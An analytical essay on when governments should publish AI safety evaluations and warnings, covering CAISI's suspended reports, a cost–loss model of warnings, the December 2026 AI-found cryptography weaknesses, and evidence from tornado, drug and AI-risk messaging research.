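Officials sometimes publish findings to discourage people from using a product. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department released an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Lutnick's department also promotes American AI abroad, so readers had a reason to separate CAISI's measurements, which may well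 have been sound, from his conclusion.

Lawyers call this kind of announcement adverse publicity. In the standard study, *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), the American law professor Ernest Gellhorn noted that a press release could hurt a company more than the penalties Congress had authorised. An agency can issue one in an afternoon at almost no cost, and customers may leave the same day. A fine usually comes after the company has had a chance to defend itself.

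In the best-known American case, shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, health secretary Arthur Flemming announced that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats, and advised people not to buy the fruit unless they knew it was safe. Holiday sales collapsed. Most of the crop turned out to be clean, and the government later paid growers millions of dollars.

Gellhorn wanted agencies to set rules for themselves rather than stay silent, since people need to know about dangerous products. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations based on his work. It advised agencies to keep to the facts, give the company advance notice where practicable, and correct an error as prominently as they made it.

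In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011), Nathan Cortez found that most agencies had never adopted such rules, and that the internet had made their announcements spread faster and stay visible longer. Courts also offer companies little help, because they often decline to review a press release on the grounds that it is not a final decision that changes anyone's legal rights.

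Frontier developers can defend themselves against a government warning better than cranberry growers could. OpenAI can publish a rebuttal within hours, and millions of people will see it. But a company that is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in 2026, has a lot to lose from an official statement that its model is unsafe. The prospect of such a statement gives UK AISI and CAISI some power over developers, which they otherwise mostly lack.

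### The instruction to stop publishing

CAISI lost much of that power in June 2026. A week after Trump signed the order on pre-release review, officials told it to pause its public reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's account of the Wall Street Journal story that revealed the instruction. CAISI could continue testing and share its findings inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

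The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed published review could help attackers by revealing which safeguards failed and how the testers got past them. If the tests are classified, even a score might hint at what the questions cover. Companies may also show testers more when they know nobody will publish the results.

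These concerns are reasonable, but they don't match what CAISI published next. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but quotes the company's market value on 17 July, so it appeared more than five weeks after the instruction. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July. In both, CAISI told the public which freely available models were good at hacking and would help with it without refusing. A criminal would find that more useful than a report on a closed model, whose developer can add filters or cut off the user.

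The pause therefore seems to have applied mainly to American models at first. Officials may have thought Chinese open models fell outside Trump's order, since the framework covers only closed models. They may also have been more comfortable publicly criticizing foreign products than American ones. The public evidence fits either explanation.

Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd had asked in June for CAISI to publish where possible. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the block on model reports, in a letter released by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had stopped following an instruction in Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, although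 the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered it. The security argument can't explain this gap, because knowing that a chatbot repeats propaganda doesn't help anyone hack.

Researchers objected to the secrecy around the whole review. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, complained that almost nobody knew what was in the White House framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

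CAISI had stopped publishing its research by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story's wording suggests that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had ended too.

### What outsiders lose when evaluations are secret

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The US government crash-tests cars and publishes the data, so a family can compare two models before buying. A hospital choosing between two American AI systems gets no such help from its own government and has to rely mostly on what the developers report about themselves. The DeepSeek case shows how flattering such self-reported results can be.

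When reviews are classified, outside researchers also lose the chance to find mistakes. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21% on the Chrome test in its own report, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave the same model 24% and did not explain the change. The difference is small and may have an innocent cause, such as a new set-up, but anyone can ask about it because both numbers are public. In a classified review, only a few officials could notice a similar discrepancy, and they might be the people who made the mistake.

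Secrecy also makes it harder to warn people convincingly. The NCSC's December advice to patch within hours is expensive to follow, but it was based on a UK AISI test that IT managers could read about. Without that published result, the agency would have had to ask them to believe the danger was real without seeing the evidence. Classified findings may still reach large companies with security clearances and government contacts, but probably not a small water utility, which may need the warning more.

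Members of Congress also have trouble judging what the government has done when its analysis is unpublished. When they questioned officials about the June order against Anthropic, they could not compare CAISI's unpublished analysis with the company's account.

UK AISI fills part of the gap by publishing its findings on American models. That leaves the American public depending on a foreign institute.

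Governments can publish test results without releasing everything they found. CAISI and UK AISI gave scores, methods and limits for Kimi K3 without printing a working attack. Security researchers who find a software flaw customarily tell the manufacturer privately, then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not a fix is ready. CAISI could do the same with weaknesses in a model's safeguards. It could publish a score for the model's general hacking skill on the day the model goes on sale, because the company would have nothing to patch and waiting wouldn't protect anyone for long.

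## When a public warning is justified and whether it works

Officials often don't know how serious a danger is when they have to decide whether to warn the public. Waiting can leave people exposed to harm they could have avoided. But a false alarm can lead people to spend money on precautions they don't need, and they may ignore the next warning.

### A cost–loss model of the decision

Weather forecasters use cost–loss models to work out when a precaution is worth its price. The same reasoning applies to a public warning about AI if officials can estimate four quantities:

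- p, the chance that the danger is real
- B, the loss a warning would avert if the danger is real
- C, the cost of the precautions people take
- K, the credibility officials lose if the alarm is false

Officials should warn when

pB > C + (1 − p)K

People pay for precautions whether or not the danger is real, so C counts in full. Officials lose credibility only if the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − p. Collecting the terms in p gives

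p > (C + K) / (B + K)

As an invented example, suppose B is £1,000 million, C is £20 million and K is £30 million. The threshold is then 50/1,030, or about 4.9%. If the chance of real danger is 10%, a warning would on average avert £100 million in harm and cost £47 million, so officials should issue it. If the chance is 3%, it would on average avert £30 million and cost £49 million, so they should wait.

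With these figures, officials who warned every time the chance reached 5% would be right to do so, even though about 19 in 20 of their warnings would be false alarms. The loss of credibility, K, raises the threshold from 2% to 5% and is the hardest of the four figures to estimate.

### Why officials leave out the details

A detailed warning can help attackers as well as defenders. If the details would help attackers do £600 million of damage when the danger is real, the warning prevents a net £400 million of damage instead of £1,000 million. The threshold probability for publishing then rises to 50/430, or about 11.6%, so officials need to be more than twice as confident that the danger is real before they publish.

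They can avoid helping attackers by writing a vaguer warning, but this also lowers B, because a company that doesn't know which of its systems is weak can't fix that one first. C may rise too, because companies that have nothing to fix may take precautions anyway.

| Warning | B | Help to attackers | C | K | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, useless to attackers | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 4.9% |
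| Detailed, useful to attackers | 1,000 | 600 | 20 | 30 | 11.6% |
| Vague | 700 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 6.8% |
| Vague, with many needless precautions | 700 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 12.3% |

Officials can use the threshold to decide whether a warning is better than silence, but not to choose the best warning. If the chance of real danger is 50%, the detailed warning that helps attackers is worth 165 on average. The vague warning with needless precautions is worth 275, even though its threshold is slightly higher. If C and K stay the same, leaving out the details is better as long as the vague version keeps more than 400 of the 1,000 in benefits.

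### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries independently while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting code cannot remove them. Organisations have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said NIST's standards for these methods rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

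*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private conversations going back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Britain's NCSC then learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

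The public found out on 2 December, in two American statements with different tones.

| Date | Who | How serious | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | "A significant threat", together with quantum computing | Speed up the switch immediately |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Speed up the switch |
| 3 December | NCSC | New and valid, but "no immediate threat" | Meet the existing deadlines |
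| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | No immediate threat to the public | Follow the NSA's steps |

The two American statements can both be true, since a threat may be significant without being immediate. The NSA (2026) was also writing mainly for people who run the government's most sensitive networks. But readers had trouble reconciling the statements, and so did Reuters, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

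The timing of the NSA's warning made it harder to interpret. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the new standards use. Two days later, the NSA warned of "recent discoveries" without naming any, and Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agency meant Anthropic's paper. The confusion mattered because a practical attack on lattices would be a reason to hesitate before adopting the new standards, while the discoveries behind the NSA's warning are a reason to hurry. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, clarified on 3 December that the new discovery concerned other algorithms that were already in use.

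Neither the governments nor the companies named those algorithms. The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and Whitehouse would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a better attack that runs on ordinary computers, one that runs on quantum computers, or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. Only the first would be dangerous before anyone builds a large quantum computer. Postlethwaite saw no public evidence favouring any of the three.

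The NSA told organisations to list every place where they use cryptography, assess the risks, and start with the most urgent. It emphasised hardware because some devices have built-in cryptography that their owners can never update. The NSA also told operators to remove several methods that the US government has not approved for its own use, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA did not say that anyone had weakened those methods, and it suggested longer keys for RSA, an established algorithm, as a stopgap.

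Whitehouse said ordinary people should generally not worry about their bank accounts, and that those who use reputable services and accept automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything more. About 70% of British internet traffic already had it. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment and called the danger neither imminent nor pervasive.

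Investors were less calm. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared in the days around the warnings. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics the companies neither named nor ruled out. According to The Rupture Brief, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

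### Who controls the research now

Within days the debate moved from what to disclose to who may look for such weaknesses at all. On 7 December, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that the NSA was considering broad limits on AI-powered cryptography research. Two unnamed people said the agency might require researchers to hold security clearances for sensitive work and to show it significant findings first. They also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but was unsure whether every company had complied.

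The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". His comment suggests that officials were giving the companies some direction, but it doesn't prove that they requested a pause.

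Critics think restricting AI encryption research would backfire. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent experts make a similar case. The companies' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Intelligence officials reasonably worry that China could steal the work from the companies. But that is a better argument for stricter security around the findings than for limiting the research, because defenders can't prepare for a weakness they don't know about.

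### Was the warning justified?

Officials already knew the discovery was valid, so p was the chance that an adversary would use such a weakness before organisations had switched. Nobody outside government can estimate that chance well, but the NSA said adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A message that must stay secret for ten years is therefore at risk from an attack that is still years away.

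The other quantities favoured a warning. Organisations had to switch anyway because of quantum computers, so C was only the extra cost of moving sooner. President Trump had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems, and Britain's deadline for high-priority systems is the end of 2030. K was also small, because quantum computers made the advice sound even if no AI-assisted attack ever came. Since B was large, the threshold was probably very low.

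Withholding the details also did less harm than it usually would. Users warned about a faulty program need to know which program to update. Here the remedy was the same whichever algorithm was weak, so the vague warning kept much of its usefulness. The usual practice of publishing a flaw after 90 days would also suit this case poorly, because replacing cryptography takes years and other researchers would know where to look from the algorithm's name alone.

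The secrecy before 2 December is harder to defend. The NSA says an organisation that buys the wrong hardware may have to replace it later. Officials could have told buyers months earlier to insist on post-quantum protection, and they could have kept the findings secret by citing only the threat from quantum computers. They may have needed part of that time to check the findings and protect their own systems. But the companies withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how much of the delay was necessary.

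### What makes people act

Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry summarised decades of research on floods, hurricanes, chemical accidents and other hazards in *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012). In their model, a person first has to receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand it. The person then works through a series of questions:

1. Is there a real threat?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
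3. What could I do?
4. Which option is best?
5. Do I need to do it now?

People who have unanswered questions about a warning look for more information, often by asking friends or checking another channel, and do not act in the meantime. A useful warning therefore describes a specific threat, comes from a source its readers trust and gives them a step to take. Even then, some readers may lack the money, skill or time to take that step.

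How well the NSA's notice of 2 December met these three conditions depends on the reader.

| Condition | Operator of a secure US network | Owner of bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Specific threat | Partly: the operator knows which systems are at risk but not what the attack is | No: the owner can't tell whether bitcoin is affected |
| Trusted source | Mostly | Uncertain |
| A step the reader can take | Yes: list, assess, prioritise and replace | Hardly any, except selling |

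The NSA has expertise in cryptography that few organisations can match, but it also breaks codes, and some cryptographers remain wary of it. In 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had put a weakness into a standard for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. The agency's advice to adopt particular algorithms is more persuasive when others support it, as eight technology companies did on the day of the warning. Postlethwaite thought the statements implied that people with full information still considered the new methods robust.

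The model also helps explain the market's reaction. Bitcoin owners can't replace its signature scheme on their own, because the network's users have to agree on a change. Officials had given owners a reason to worry and nothing useful to do about it, so it isn't surprising that many sold.

Early signs suggest that some organisations responded as the officials hoped. The Jerusalem Post reported that Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their switch. Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027. These organisations have unusually good engineers, so their response is weak evidence of what a hospital or a town council did. NCSC officials advised "urgent action" but left their timetable unchanged, which makes the fifth question harder to answer. A manager could fairly take the unchanged timetable as permission to carry on as before,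 though Whitehouse tried to prevent that by saying the deadlines "aren't optional".

A direct, specific warning can get more people to fix a security flaw. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected a large share of websites. Weeks later, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable and emailed the administrators of half of them first (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). After eight days, 39.5% of the warned group had fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the others. Most of the warned administrators hadn't acted, even though the email named the flaw and the repair was simple. A general notice to replace cryptography across an organisation will probably change less, because that work is far harder.

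### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on K, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for factors such as tornado strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

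Survey results conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy.

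Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are a better measure than survey answers. But they couldn't observe why people died, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways they didn't measure. The safest conclusion is that false alarms do some damage, and that people tolerate far more of them than nervous officials expect.

Officials may also be able to reduce the damage by stating how sure they are. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay to salt roads against ice. They followed advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but a modest cut in false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions. None of the December statements about cryptography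 included a probability. Even a rough range for when an attack might become practical would have been more informative than "significant" or "not immediate".

AI warnings are harder to check than tornado warnings. People in Oklahoma find out within an hour whether a tornado came. But if a government warns that someone could use AI to break a cryptographic system by 2030, and nobody does, the public won't know whether the warning was wrong or helped prevent the attack.

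### What happened after drug warnings

Drug regulators have issued safety warnings for decades, and prescription records show how doctors responded. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (2012), by Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues, reviewed 49 studies of warnings by the US Food and Drug Administration. Some warnings had large and immediate effects, while many had delayed effects or none. When the agency asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors tended to prescribe the drug less and increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often changed the treatment of other groups too.

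Richard Morrow and colleagues used a stronger comparison in *Influence of Drug Safety Advisories on Drug Utilisation* (2022). They studied drugs that regulators had warned about in some of four countries but not in others. Use fell by about 6% on average where regulators had issued a warning. This drop is much smaller than the most famous cases suggest, probably because researchers prefer to study warnings that attracted a lot of attention.

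A warning about a real danger can also do harm. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Christine Lu and colleagues examined the records of 11 American health plans (*Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, 2014). By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its earlier trend, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were about 22% above their earlier trend. Deaths by suicide did not change. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But the drop in treatment was large, and the FDA had wanted doctors to watch patients more closely rather than leave depression untreated.

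In the cost–loss model, this harm is part of C, and it can be much larger than the price of the recommended precaution. An AI warning could cause similar harm. A hospital warned that AI threatens encryption might delay connecting a useful system, or rush to replace its cryptography and accidentally expose patient records.

### Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers have mostly tested whether messages about AI change what people think. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present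 harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that warning people about one kind of harm does not distract them from another, at least in the short term.

A second experiment found a side effect similar to the drug results. Sacha Altay and Gilardi labelled some news headlines as AI-generated and showed them to nearly 5,000 people (*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*, 2024). The label reduced trust in both true and false headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, but it shows that a vague caution can reduce trust in accurate information.

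Neither experiment measured whether anyone took a precaution. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults and found that half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. It also found that 76% thought it very or extremely important to be able to recognise AI-made content, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. In Lindell and Perry's terms, these results suggest that people have already accepted the threat but lack a step they can take.

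No study directly shows how well a government warning about AI protects people. The AI experiments measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and the tornado and drug studies, which did measure behaviour, concern familiar hazards.

### Panic, fatigue and politics

Officials often justify saying little by citing fear of panic. Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists have studied disasters since the 1950s and found that mass panic is rare. People usually look for information, help each other and leave in a fairly orderly way. Financial assets are the main exception, because people who expect others to sell or withdraw their money gain by doing so first. In September 2007, customers of the British bank Northern Rock withdrew about £1 billion in a day after news that it needed emergency support. They stopped only when the government guaranteed their deposits.

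Fear of a run was therefore a fair reason to choose words carefully in December 2026, and Whitehouse was right to mention bank accounts. But secrecy also affected markets. Caputo and colleagues write that the seemingly mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but this reassurance came a day after the warning. A single statement on 2 December, agreed with the companies and Britain, could have included that reassurance from the start.

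Fatigue is a bigger problem when an alert never ends. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States introduced a colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism. The scale never fell below yellow, and it gave most people no action to take. In 2011 the government replaced it with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a set date. Cryptography officials could also put an expiry date on their warning by promising to update their assessment every few months, even if they still can't name the algorithm.

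Warnings can also help the people who issue them. Robb Willer found in *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004) that President George W. Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points after a terror warning. This gives the public a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't show that officials timed the warnings to raise his approval. In December 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded to the companies' announcement with a statement that included some fairly mild self-promotion, praising the "historic White House Accord" they had signed in September. The companies also benefit from warning about what their models can do, because the warning advertises the models.

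The technical findings in this case are partly protected against political use, because the NCSC confirmed them and the companies are spending their own money to switch early. A stronger safeguard would be to have a few security-cleared cryptographers outside government read the findings and say publicly whether the warning is proportionate, which they could do without revealing the algorithm. Anthropic showed its lattice research to outside cryptographers before publishing it, so the arrangement is practical, although the new findings are more sensitive.

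Withholding a warning can do harm that the basic model leaves out. From the late 1980s British ministers assured the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle. In March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people. A public inquiry later concluded that officials had not lied but had been so worried about an overreaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, and that the public felt betrayed after the announcement.

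The model can include this as L, the credibility officials lose if they stay silent about a danger that proves real. The threshold becomes (C + K) / (B + K + L). With the first set of figures and an L of 200, it falls from 4.9% to about 4.1%. The change is small because B is already large. L matters much more when a warning would avert little immediate harm, as with a weakness that nobody can exploit yet. If B were only 100, the threshold would be about 38% without L and about 15% with an L of 200.
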